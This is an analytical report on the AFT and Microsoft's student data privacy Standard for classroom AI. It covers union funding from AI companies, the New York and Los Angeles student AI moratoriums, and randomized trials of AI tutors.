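Microsoft must give customers a way to learn in advance about any new subcontractor that will handle their data, and a reasonable chance to object on privacy, security or compliance grounds. If the district still doesn't approve after Microsoft has tried to address its concerns, it can cancel the affected product without a penalty before the notice period ends. This is much easier than proving a material breach. But the right to cancel is in the general terms, not the ten principles, so a district should check that its rider includes it.

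### How many districts have asked

Spelhaug told Keierleber that about two dozen districts were interested. That is roughly 0.2% of the country's districts, and a district can express interest without signing the rider. The number of students affected would depend on the size of the districts, since two dozen big-city systems would teach millions of children but the same number of rural ones might teach fewer than a single suburb.

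A district takes on little legal risk by adopting the terms, since the Standard gives it no new duties. The work of requesting and checking the terms is more likely to deter districts. Microsoft could remove most of that work by writing the protections into its standard contract for all US schools, which would also make Smith's September statement true.

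## Why are a teachers' union and Microsoft working together?

Microsoft and the AFT began working together on AI nearly three years before Weingarten and Smith signed the Standard. In December 2023, Microsoft announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the American union federation that includes the AFT. The company promised to brief labor leaders on AI, listen to workers when developing it, and stay neutral in organizing campaigns by AFL-CIO unions. It also planned workshops with the AFT through 2026. These details come from *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a critical history compiled from public sources for union members.

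The AFT then wrote its own rules for classroom AI. In June 2024, a committee of 67 members published "Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools", with nine principles for protecting students and keeping families informed. The committee assumed that AI was in schools to stay, writing that "we must adapt and integrate it into our work". No company had to follow the guardrails. A year later, the union's executive council resolved in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction* to get them into local labor contracts and state laws. The Standard puts some of the same ideas into contracts between school districts and their suppliers.

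In August 2024, Microsoft and the AFT held a three-day symposium on AI in Chicago. The union acknowledged on social media that Microsoft was paying for part of its AI work but did not say how much. Microsoft's funding therefore predates the Academy by at least 11 months.

### Who pays for the Academy, and who runs it

The idea for the Academy came from Roy Bahat, who heads Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund that invests in AI start-ups. He also teaches at Berkeley's business school and belongs to the AFT. Bahat had studied the training centers that unions run for culinary and construction workers, and in January 2025 he suggested to Weingarten that teachers should have one for AI. The AFT said he would join the Academy's board.

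In the older centers, employers typically help pay to train their future workers. The Academy's corporate funders instead sell software to the school districts that employ teachers, which is why their money has caused so much argument inside the union.

The companies pledged $23 million over five years. Fortune (2025) gives the shares:

- Microsoft: $12.5 million
- OpenAI: $8 million, plus $2 million in technical resources
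- Anthropic: $500,000

Microsoft's share is 54% of the total. The total comes to $57.50 for each of the 400,000 educators the Academy hopes to train. That might pay for an online course or a short workshop, but a longer program would need other funding.

The National Academy for AI Instruction tells members on its website that the AFT "retains full control over content and messaging". At a briefing in May 2026, Weingarten said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the training curriculum, Sparks reported. She is in a good position to know, but she also negotiated the partnership and has an interest in defending it. Outsiders would struggle to check this because, as of August 2025, the union had not published its contracts with the companies.

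A company can also influence training without changing the curriculum. OpenAI counts engineering support, computing access and technical guidance among its contributions. A photograph in UFT's *AI academy launches* shows a trainer working with two Queens teachers on a Microsoft program at the launch. Teachers who train on Microsoft's software can learn to question AI, but they also get used to the software.

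The union's leaders acted before its executive council formally endorsed the plan. *An Uncomfortable Union* (Cherkin and Champney, 2026) reports that Weingarten and Mulgrew signed an agreement with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on June 10, 2025. They announced the Academy on July 8, and the AFT's executive council endorsed it on July 22. The council may have approved the plan informally beforehand, but its minutes are not public.

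Privacy terms took much longer. At the same May briefing, Weingarten said the companies had been slower to accept the Academy's privacy and safety standards because they would have to change their products. In her speech that day, she said all three companies had "agreed in principle", but "it's not done until it's done". *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union was still negotiating when its convention met in July.

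This account is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of the Standard as principles it had "long championed". If Microsoft already followed those principles, it would have had little to change. Weingarten was talking about all three companies, so the delay may have had more to do with the other two, and a negotiator naturally wants the concessions she gained to seem hard to win. Still, the companies had funded the Academy for most of a year without accepting its privacy terms, which suggests the terms were more than a formality.

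### What the union gets

Weingarten explained the strategy frankly to other labor leaders in January 2024. She said education technology companies had tried to replace teachers, failed, and then realized that "to make money, they had to actually work with educators". She also said that "you can work with people, even if you don't like them". A software company has reason to negotiate with a union that buys very little software, because teachers can leave a product unused after a district has paid for it, and their union can campaign against the purchase.

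Mulgrew gave a similar reason. "Technology is routinely weaponized against us," he told the UFT's newspaper when the Academy opened, and he wanted the union to take control of AI in education.

The AFT also wanted rules that it didn't expect Congress to pass. At an AI conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Weingarten predicted that any regulation would come "state by state". The union had already approached some companies about baseline rules such as data privacy agreements. Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025) quotes her as saying "we chose carefully", though she would not name the companies the union had avoided. She worried that a teacher might "trip inadvertently" and put pupils' data where government officials could later get it.

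Part of the union's concern is teachers' own legal exposure. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that teachers who uploaded student work to Claude for Teachers might violate FERPA unless their district had approved it, according to Sparks. A teacher trying to save an hour of grading is badly placed to judge this. If the district and the company agree on terms in advance, she is less likely to get into trouble.

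The Standard protects teachers' data as well as pupils'. It covers teachers' prompts and lesson plans, so Microsoft can't use them to train a product that might do part of a teacher's job. Union leaders have stressed the benefit to children, which is the more popular argument, but protecting teachers is closer to a union's usual work.

Another reason is the training itself. Weingarten complained in Las Vegas that President Trump wanted teachers to teach AI but had provided "not one cent" for it. Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reports that, after federal cuts, she saw the companies' money as a crucial investment in preparing teachers. The union may also hope to recruit members. In June 2024, an AFT local in San Antonio signed up three new members at an AI training session it held with Microsoft.

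### What Microsoft gets

Smith said Microsoft funded the Academy because teachers needed a strong voice in how companies develop and use AI. In the launch announcement, he said it would let them tell the industry how to make AI that "better serves kids". The announcement also included a promise to use "feedback cycles" to refine the tools based on classroom experience. Advice from thousands of teachers would be valuable to any software company, and it is more useful to Microsoft now that the Standard restricts what the company can learn from classroom data.

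Smith also hoped that the Standard would build trust in classroom AI. Microsoft could realistically hope that districts would treat it as the safer supplier when they bought AI for teachers or older students. But it can't have expected the union's signature to reopen New York's elementary classrooms to student-facing AI, since Weingarten also wanted such tools kept out of them.

In 2025 Microsoft also gave $325,000 to the National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union, to develop AI training. Microsoft Elevate has a budget of more than $4 billion in cash and technology services for AI training. The $12.5 million for the Academy equals about 0.3% of that, and the National Education Association grant is much smaller.

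Microsoft may benefit in two other ways, though these are inferences, since Smith has not given either as a reason. The first is an advantage over Google, which leads the school market and does not fund the Academy. In July 2026, AFT delegates passed a resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, to seek a ban on technology companies that cannot or will not meet the union's standards. If school systems adopted that policy, Google would have to accept terms that Microsoft had helped to write or lose those customers.

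The other is influence over future laws. Legislators often start from an existing text, and the Standard is now available to copy. Its exclusion of general-purpose products would be worth far more to Microsoft in a statute than in a two-year contract. A company that expects regulation has an interest in supplying the first draft, though no public evidence shows that Microsoft signed for this reason.

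### A union that polices its funder

In October, the World Socialist Web Site published the sharpest attack on the partnership, *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The site belongs to the International Committee of the Fourth International, a Trotskyist organization that regards union leaders as a bureaucracy working against their members. Renae Cassimeda argues in the article that the AFT, without a vote by educators, made the deal with the company that "bankrolls" its Academy.

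Some of her criticisms of the text are fair, such as those of its two-year term and its exclusion of products like Teams. But she also concludes that the union has agreed to police its own members for Microsoft, because the bans on unreviewed grading and automated discipline don't bind the company. That goes too far, since the Standard gives the Academy no power to punish teachers.

The Academy has a conflict of interest, whether or not one shares Cassimeda's politics. It is supposed to hold Microsoft to the Standard, but Microsoft has pledged more than half of the Academy's launch money. If the Academy found that Microsoft had trained a model on pupils' essays, it would have to publicly accuse its largest known funder, possibly before Microsoft had paid the full pledge.

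Microsoft's funding could influence how the Standard is enforced even if nobody is corrupt. The Standard leaves a lot to judgment, such as how long a "reasonable" repair should take. Academy staff who depend on Microsoft's support might give it an extra month, or accept its reading of an ambiguous clause, and believe they were being practical. A district would probably never find out, because it can see only summaries of the audits. The conflict of interest also affects competition, since the union wants to exclude companies that reject a standard negotiated with one of its funders.

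AFT members objected to the funding long before the Standard existed. On September 17, 2025, the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions voted to oppose the AFT's acceptance of the $23 million. CFT, the AFT's California affiliate, followed on October 4 with a resolution that called the money a "massive conflict of interest" (CFT, 2025). CFT argued that the funding undermined members who were trying to keep untested AI tools out of their workplaces or stop employers from using them to replace staff. It barred its officers and staff from taking pay from education technology companies or attending events those companies sponsored. It also asked the AFT to disclose the legal and financial terms of its partnerships.

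Before the July 2026 convention, the AFT (2026) published a proposed resolution from the Washington Teachers' Union, its local in Washington, D.C. The local complained that the AFT had become too close to companies making "thinly veiled sales pitches", which made it "harder to demand strict regulations". It wanted the AFT to seek a block on AI use until such regulations were in place.

Other members were more willing to work with the Academy. In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, DeAngelis (2025) and Lauren Monaco, both UFT chapter leaders, wrote that ordinary members had little input into its launch. They wanted courses to cover racial bias, labor conditions and the environmental impact of data centers, so that the Academy would not become "a rubber stamp for tech companies".

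In her email to supporters on the day of the launch, archived by Political Emails, Weingarten called concerns about technology companies in education "legitimate" and said she shared many of them. The AFT explains in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* that it works with the companies out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". It argues that companies will build classroom AI with or without teachers, so it would rather be "at the table" than "on the menu". It also says it does not endorse any company.

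That is a good reason to negotiate with Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why the union should take Microsoft's money. The AFT could have demanded the same privacy terms and paid for the training with its own money. It collected $220 million in dues in the year to mid-2024 and ended the year with a $3 million surplus. The companies' pledges together average $4.6 million a year, or about 2% of those dues. The union would have had to cut something else, but it could probably have afforded a smaller program.

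In the AFT's favor, the same figures show that losing Microsoft's money would hurt the Academy much more than the union. The AFT also has its own right to expel Microsoft or seek a court order, and it has given up a large donor before. Cherkin and Champney recall that the union received almost $11 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, then cut ties after members objected to the foundation's influence on education.

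The union's policy on research is harder to reconcile with its funding. In May, Weingarten called for research on AI in education that "should not be paid for by the industries whose products are being researched", and delegates made this union policy in July. In September she signed an agreement under which Microsoft pays for a study of AI in education, although the researchers control it. If the union accepts that safeguards can make Microsoft's money safe for research, it should explain why it wants to ban industry funding outright for other studies. If it doesn't accept this, Microsoft's funding of the Academy is also a problem.

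Publishing the funding contracts would answer some of the criticism, because union members could see whether Microsoft may withhold payments and for what reasons. Giving enforcement to a body that takes no money from the companies it supervises would be better.

### Where the partners disagree

The money has not kept Weingarten from opposing her funders in public. On May 27, 2026, at the National Press Club in Washington, Weingarten (2026), in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, presented a ten-point plan for schools. Among other things, she called for:

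- no screens through second grade, including for tests, without a compelling reason such as a pupil's special needs;
- no student-facing AI in elementary schools, and supervision by educators when older students use it;
- no companion chatbots until at least age 16;
- a privacy standard that companies must meet before they can sell AI to schools;
- a "tech tax" on large technology companies to help pay for the disruption AI causes, including lost jobs.

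She supported the screen limits with research by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who found that national reading and math scores tended to start falling after states expanded classroom technology. As she conceded, this doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. The evidence also mostly concerns laptops and older software, so it bears only indirectly on AI tutors.

Weingarten's own position is not entirely settled. The day before the speech, Newark's school district publicized her visit to watch elementary pupils use Khanmigo, an AI tutor that runs on Microsoft technology. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* contrasts the announcement's friendly tone with her remarks in Washington that students needed "real human beings, not robots, and not chatbots".

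Microsoft and Weingarten are closest on companion chatbots, which Microsoft agreed to keep out of its educational products. They are much further apart on student-facing AI. Microsoft is piloting Learning Zone this year and, according to the California affiliate's resolution, wants "students in every school across the country" to have access to AI education. That goal could be compatible with keeping young children off chatbots, since lessons about AI don't require using one. But a company that sells classroom software has little reason to want children kept off it.

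AFT spokesman Andrew Crook told Chalkbeat that the companies' agreement in principle did not cover the tax because the union had not asked them about it. Leaving it out was probably sensible bargaining, since Microsoft could accept limits on student data far more easily than a new tax, but it also shows how narrow the agreement is.

Their most direct conflict was over state law. In 2025 the AFT "fought very hard", in Weingarten's words, against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft's lobbyists were among those pushing for the ban. The Senate rejected it in July 2025, the same month Microsoft and the union launched the Academy. Weingarten's union was taking money to train teachers from a company that had reportedly lobbied to block the state rules she thought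 most likely to protect teachers.

Weingarten's demands on December 1, 2026 went well beyond schools. She called for a pause on the most dangerous frontier AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify themselves to become more capable without human direction. She argued that commercial competition was driving development faster than people could understand or govern it. "We cannot leave Silicon Valley to police itself," she wrote. In February, Smith had said nearly the opposite, that AI companies didn't need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety.

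Such a pause would barely affect the products in the Standard, since Microsoft could keep selling a reading tutor built on an existing model. But a pause could badly damage the company's wider business, which is spending about $190 billion on data centers this year, according to the World Socialist Web Site. The AFT has also challenged that spending boom. On September 15, six days after Weingarten stood beside Smith to announce the Standard, the union asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the financial risks of the AI industry's debts because it feared that a crash would damage its members' pensions.

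All this counts against the idea that Microsoft has bought the union's silence, but it doesn't settle the narrower worry about enforcement. A speech about a tax that Congress is unlikely to pass does Microsoft little harm, while a finding that the company had broken the Standard could drive customers away.

### A substitute for law, or a step toward one?

The union seems to be bargaining with Microsoft mainly because regulation is missing. Weingarten asked for laws before and after she signed the Standard, and she still demands rules that Microsoft has not accepted. Unions also know how to negotiate contracts. The deal could still become an excuse not to legislate, as Fairplay fears, even if Weingarten never intended that.

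Microsoft's side looks more like an effort to win customers and protect its reputation, though it comes with real legal obligations. Microsoft accepted liability to districts and agreed to pay for a study it can't suppress, which a company interested only in publicity would not have done. But the deal's exclusions and opt-in design also suit Microsoft.

There is less evidence that the union and Microsoft are working together to pass legislation. The clearest sign would be a specific bill that both supported, especially one that covered general-purpose AI in schools and let state attorneys general enforce it, because Microsoft would then be accepting more than it had already promised. Its support for a law that only copied the Standard would be weaker evidence, because that law would hold competitors to rules Microsoft already follows.

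The House Republicans' privacy bills are an earlier test. If their single set of national rules would override stricter student privacy laws in states such as New York, the AFT would probably oppose that part. Microsoft could join it, stay out of the dispute, or lobby for the override, as it reportedly did for the ban on state AI rules. Federal lobbying reports would help only a little because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Testimony and letters to Congress would be more useful, particularly if Microsoft cited the Standard as proof that schools don't need a law.

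Enforcement would show how much the Standard does beyond generating publicity. If the study Microsoft must fund finds that one of its products works poorly for some groups of pupils, the Academy will have to decide how hard to press the company that pays for much of its work.

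## Do privacy rules answer the objections of parents and school districts?

On September 2, 2026, five days before Weingarten and Smith signed the Standard, the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of generative AI. Privacy came up in both cities, but officials talked mainly about learning, and the Standard has few rules about learning.

### New York's one-year moratorium

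New York City's moratorium for the 2026-27 school year covers all software with student-facing generative AI, from 2-K (the city's classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. ChatGPT, Claude and similar services are also banned in every grade, according to Hidalgo (2026) in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC.

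Much of the AI in New York City's classrooms came as part of other products. The city is dropping more than 38 programs it used to allow, or switching off their AI features. The programs include Amira, an AI reading tutor, and software from the textbook publisher HMH. If a company cannot separate the AI from the rest of a product, the city will remove the whole product.

In high schools, up to 50,000 students can use one of five approved programs under a trained teacher's supervision, in at most five classes per school:

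- Quill, for reading closely and supporting claims with evidence: 15 minutes a week.
- Edia, a step-by-step math coach: 20 minutes a week.
- Brisk Teaching, for practice with texts or videos the teacher has picked: 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week.
- Playlab, for examining AI output for bias and reasoning: two assignments per marking period.
- Intel AI-Ready Schools, for semester-long projects on community problems: one class period a week.

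Every high school student also takes two 45-minute lessons a year on what AI is and what can go wrong with it.

The city makes exceptions for students with disabilities who need assistive technology, for students learning English, and for career programs such as computer science. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI, but they can't use it to grade. Hidalgo adds that they can't use it to decide who graduates or to counsel a student in crisis. New York is stricter on grading than the Standard, which lets companies sell essay-grading software as long as a teacher can review the grades.

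Mayor Zohran Mamdani and his schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, explained their reasons at the press conference (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Samuels argued that children learn by working through hard problems, getting them wrong and trying again, and that they don't learn when an app does that work for them. Mamdani said the only studies he had seen showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students were sponsored by companies that stood to profit. He also promised that big technology companies would not mine children's data, and Samuels objected to classroom technology when teachers and parents don't know "what information they're collecting".

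The policy reversed the city's March proposal, a traffic-light system that put almost all student use of AI in the yellow category, leaving the decision to individual teachers. According to ArcaMax, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter asking for an immediate pause instead. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Samuels later conceded that the draft "missed the mark".

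Parents had wanted a two-year moratorium. Mamdani said one year would give the city time to judge the results, and the city could extend the policy if necessary. A coalition of students, teachers, parents, officials and outside experts will study the moratorium and the pilots, then publish recommendations. The city has reversed its position on AI before. It blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, and by that May the chancellor at the time was ready to "embrace" it.

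### Los Angeles goes further, almost by accident

The Los Angeles school district blocked its estimated 378,000 students, of all ages, from using generative AI on district-issued laptops and tablets. Until then, students aged 13 and older could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators made the change on their own authority. They considered it in the spirit of the school board's June vote to limit screen time, although that vote did not limit AI.

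Kelly Gonez, who chairs the board's AI committee, had thought the old rules still applied. Neither she nor her colleague Nick Melvoin objected to the moratorium, but Melvoin was uncomfortable that such a large step "didn't really come from the board". Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens, who had come to demand a moratorium, had to rewrite their speeches at the podium.

A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed "instructional use and safeguards". The committee is due to send the board its recommendations by the end of the school year. Teachers can keep using AI on district devices.

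The ban raises its own privacy concern, because keeping children away from AI can involve watching them more closely. The district enforces it with Lightspeed, a web filter that can also record a student's use of each app "to the second", an official told Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. The district plans to show those records to families, teachers and the board. Many parents would probably welcome the records, which would let them check whether the screen limits are working. But a parent who wants both to limit AI and to protect their child's privacy has reason to ask how long the district keeps them.

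A student can do homework with AI on a personal device, but the filter still applies if she signs in with her district account.

The restrictions may spread. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium. Republican-led Utah passed a law this year that bans schools from grading with AI, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026).

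### Four kinds of objection

Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* reports that New York parents and their allies cited student privacy, cognitive development, creativity and the environment when they took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall. Apart from the environment, which the Standard doesn't address, the complaints about classroom AI concern privacy, learning, children's well-being, and parents' lack of a say.

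The Standard offers critics a lot on privacy. Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked New York to pause "student data-mining AI products". A district that adopts the Standard gets a ban on selling student data or using it to train AI.

But the products that angered New York parents mostly came from companies other than Microsoft. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three who leads the group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, told Keierleber that she became alarmed when her fourth grader said AI reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. City Council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints about children having to talk into AI programs to learn to read. Microsoft's signature doesn't cover other suppliers' reading programs, and none of the five programs in New York's pilots is a Microsoft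 product. Microsoft offers Copilot Chat only to students aged 13 and older, so most of the children under New York's moratorium were too young to use it.

The Standard does least to answer the second group of objections, which are about learning. It requires companies to test whether their tools work worse for some groups of students, and Microsoft must fund an independent study of this. But companies don't have to show that their tools help students learn. New York City, by contrast, will consider evidence of a tool's effect on instruction, along with its safety and transparency, when it reviews classroom technology. The city will bar any tool that is not "mission-critical to learning", so a product could meet every term of the Standard and still fail the review.

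The rules partly answer concerns about students' well-being. Microsoft has agreed to keep companion features out of its educational products, and New York bans companion chatbots outright, so the two largely agree on the most worrying kind of product. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in New York, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers need protection too, because even adults use ordinary chatbots "as a form of free therapy". The Standard usefully requires companies to evaluate how their tools respond to a student in crisis, but it doesn't limit how long students can use a tool or set a minimum age. Weingarten wants age limits too, but the contract she signed doesn't include them.

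The Standard does little to give parents a say. Districts decide whether to buy the tool, whether to add the privacy terms and which features to turn on, and the Standard doesn't require them to consult families. The moratoriums have much the same weakness. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, complained to Klein that New York's parents had expected a voice and instead received a finished policy. In Los Angeles, officials gave activists the policy they wanted without asking the elected board. Parents who wanted their children to use an AI tutor had no more say in these decisions than parents who objected.

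### Clancy, Golin and their critics

Clancy called the Standard "a giant nothingburger" because it failed to address parents' concerns about student well-being and learning. This is harsh but mostly fair on those two subjects, with the companion ban as the main exception. But it is wrong about the agreement as a whole, which bans training on even anonymous student data. That ban goes beyond federal law, and a district can go to court over it.

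She was also disappointed by New York's one-year moratorium, which covers 600,000 children and which she had campaigned for. She told Klein that the city's screen-time limits after second grade are "only easily ignored recommendations" and that the pilots would make high school students "guinea pigs for big tech". Her objections are not unreasonable, but if the moratorium did not satisfy her, a contract about data was never likely to.

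Josh Golin of Fairplay welcomed the unions' work but said they should never have had to do it. His main criticism, in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*, was that the deal "elides the most important question of all", whether students should be using AI products in school at all. Fairplay wants schools to pause all generative AI for five years, until someone can establish that it is safe and helps children learn. In *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), Fairplay praised Los Angeles for doing "exactly what it should do".

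Golin is right that the Standard doesn't answer this question, but a contract between a supplier and its customers wouldn't be expected to. A district can refuse student-facing AI without Microsoft's consent. The privacy terms would still be useful there, because its teachers may use AI on student work. His other worry, that schools will mistake good privacy terms for a recommendation, is more serious, and the AFT's publicity made that mistake easier. Its press release announced protections for "the safety of students, families and educators", which sounds broader than data protection.

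Part of the unions' reply is that they never offered the Standard as an alternative to restrictions. Weingarten issued a statement supporting New York's moratorium on the morning Mamdani announced it. A week later, explaining why the unions had negotiated with Microsoft, she said that "we can get angrier and angrier, or we can act decisively". She also said, in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, that the agreement would give parents and educators control of children's education, "not ed tech". This is at least partly true for educators, since districts can hold Microsoft to the terms, but it is an exaggeration for parents.

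Michael Mulgrew of the UFT had a better argument, which he made before the Microsoft deal was public. He praised New York's screen limits but complained that the AI policy left "many questions unanswered", including how the city would press suppliers for safeguards. "Let's start at the source," he said in ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026), instead of expecting schools to work out afterward whether a product fits the policy. The company can change the product for everyone at once, while a ban depends on thousands of teachers and a web filter. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, found that shutting AI out of schools is technically very difficult because it is now part of many other tools. Mulgrew's argument supports negotiating with suppliers over any aspect of a product, not just privacy, including whether customers can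 switch the AI off.

Microsoft's Justin Spelhaug told Keierleber that AI can hold back students' progress when schools use it "in a casual way", without oversight from teachers. When students use it to dig deeper into what they are studying, he said, it becomes "a pretty valuable tool in many scenarios". He added that neither learning nor children's well-being should suffer for the sake of innovation. He sensibly concedes much of Clancy's point, because if the benefit depends on how a class uses the tool, a contract about data can't secure it.

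### Do AI tutors help students learn?

Golin went further and said there was "no evidence" that AI products teach children effectively. Three randomized trials published in 2026 complicate that claim. Randomized trials assign the tool by chance, so their results are unlikely to reflect only that keener students or better schools chose to use it.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported the best result in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. After eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor, students' math scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher, a gain that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. This was more than a typical year's progress, and stronger students gained the most.

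In August, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) published *One Click Away*, a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who used the online practice site Khan Academy with an AI tutor made small gains, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without one, probably because they seldom used the tutor.

The worst result came in October from a US university. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, studied courses taught by 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with sections of the same course without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

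Golin's "no evidence" is therefore too strong, unless he discounts companies' own research, as Mamdani does. Google both made the tutor that did well in Sierra Leone and reported the trial. That is a reason for caution, since a company can choose which product to test and which results to publicize. But random assignment makes it much harder to get a flattering result by picking the right students, so the trial deserves more weight than a company's customer survey. Still, eight weeks is too short to show whether the students kept their gains or could do as well later without the tutor.

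The Tennessee trial is the most relevant to New York's moratorium because it took place in American middle schools. It suggests that these students would lose very little by going a year without an AI tutor, but also that having one might do little harm if hardly anyone opens it. These findings complicate the case both for and against the moratorium.

New York assumes that high school students are ready for carefully supervised AI. The university trial is a reason to doubt that older students will be fine, although a tutor available throughout a college course is very different from 15 supervised minutes a week with Quill. Teachers led the sessions in the one trial with large gains, which fits Spelhaug's view. But the trials also differed in country, age group and product, so they can't show that the teachers caused the gains.

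The trials don't settle the fairness argument either. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that New York's policy was a "knee-jerk reaction" that would hurt poor children most, because better-off families will teach their children to use AI at home. He may be right about access, but if stronger students gain the most from a tutor, as in Sierra Leone, giving everyone the same tutor could also widen the gap between them and their classmates.

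A Brookings Institution study based on interviews in 50 countries concluded in January that the risks of classroom AI currently outweigh the benefits, according to LAist. Interviews are better for finding out what worries teachers and students than for measuring how much anyone learned.

Privacy is therefore only part of the debate. The Standard would presumably not have changed the results of any of the three trials. A tutor can lower students' grades even if it keeps every chat private, and good teaching doesn't prevent data leaks, so a school board has to judge learning and privacy separately. Learning comes first, because the board has no reason to buy a tool that doesn't help students learn, or to negotiate over its data. If the tool does help, the privacy terms determine whether the board can accept it safely.

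The two kinds of question also need different evidence. A lawyer can read a contract in a week, but finding out whether a tutor works in a particular district takes at least a term. A district with forty seventh-grade math classes could randomly choose twenty to get the tutor, then compare the two groups' scores on a test already scheduled for all forty. The researchers would need the students' scores and a list of which classes had access, which the district already has. Microsoft would not need to release or reuse any chats, so strict privacy terms would be little obstacle to this kind of study.

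New York has a year to do something similar. According to Mills Rodrigo, the coalition that campaigned for the moratorium complains that the city has set no metrics for evaluating the tools in its pilots. If the city doesn't choose metrics soon, next year's decision will probably depend on which teachers and parents speak up most forcefully.

### What Microsoft's guide tells parents

Microsoft published its guide, *Understanding AI for Schools*, on December 2, four days before the Standard's 90-day deadline. It explains in plain language how schools use the company's AI products, what protections they include and how much control administrators have over them.

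THE Journal gives the most detail about the control that limits students to Copilot Chat's Study and Learn mode. That mode holds back the answer at first, which responds to the complaint that AI does children's thinking for them, so the guide addresses learning as well as privacy. A randomized trial could test whether students learn more in that mode. Students may find the mode tedious and use an ordinary chatbot at home.

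Copilot Chat is also off by default for school students until an IT administrator enables it. This is probably the most reassuring fact about the product for a worried parent, because someone in the district had to decide to allow it before her child could use it.

Only the district's IT staff can operate these two controls, however. She can learn from a national guide what her child's school could do with them, but not what it has done. For that, she would have to ask the district which AI tools are on in her child's grade, whether students are limited to Study and Learn, whether the tools remember earlier sessions, and whether the district has added the Standard's terms to its contract. She might also ask what happens if she says no to the tools, since the Standard doesn't require a school to offer her child another way to do the assignment.

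Microsoft could satisfy the clause that required the guide without citing any studies on whether its tools improve learning. Even if it did, a supplier's guide would be a poor place to settle the question, for the same reason Mamdani distrusts company-sponsored research. Anya Meksin, a Los Angeles parent and deputy director of Schools Beyond Screens, told LAist that the district should start again from a "foundational question": "what is the benefit of these tools in education?" The school that assigns the tool should be able to answer that, and parents have more influence over the school than over Microsoft's guide, which families can't enforce.

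## Have other AI companies accepted the same rules?

Anthropic is the only company known to have followed Microsoft. The AFT and the UFT announced its agreement on November 10, 2026, and Keierleber named no other new signatory in his December 2 account. OpenAI, which also helps fund the Academy, had still not signed. Google, which doesn't fund it, was facing a lawsuit and letters from Congress over a separate complaint that it was making schools accept its AI.

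### What Anthropic signed up for

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026. It gives verified US educators free access to Claude, along with a library of teaching skills and links to curricula that match academic standards in all 50 states, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). Pupils can't use it, because Anthropic limits Claude to adults and this version to educators. The agreement therefore helps when a teacher pastes in the twelve-year-old's essay about her grandmother's cancer, but not when the girl asks a chatbot about it herself.

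Some of the Standard's rules matter much less for a product like this. A pupil who never logs in has no memory file to erase and can't grow attached to the chatbot. But the limits on selling data, keeping it and training on it matter as much as they do for Microsoft.

Microsoft and Anthropic signed separate copies of the same version of the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard. Microsoft's 31-page copy has blank spaces for seven more companies, but Anthropic signed its own 29-page copy. Both contain the same main definitions, two-year term, basic ban on training and exclusion of general-purpose products. That exclusion would seem to leave out the ordinary Claude chatbot.

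Certifications and exemptions are specific to each company. Microsoft's missing certificate for AI management and its exemption for Speaker Coach don't carry over to Anthropic, and Anthropic may not hold the certificates that Microsoft does. A district should check Anthropic's entries in Addenda B and C before treating the two companies' promises as equal.

### A teacher's account or a district's

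Claude for Teachers is free, whether a teacher opens an individual account or her district sets up an organization that it owns and manages. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, administrators in the district version add and remove staff and set policies, and the district holds the privacy agreement.

The Standard fits the district version much better because it applies only under an agreement between the company and a school body. A teacher who signed up alone has no such agreement, though Anthropic still promises in its own terms not to train on her conversations. If her district joins later, a feature called domain capture moves accounts verified on the district's email domain into the managed organization.

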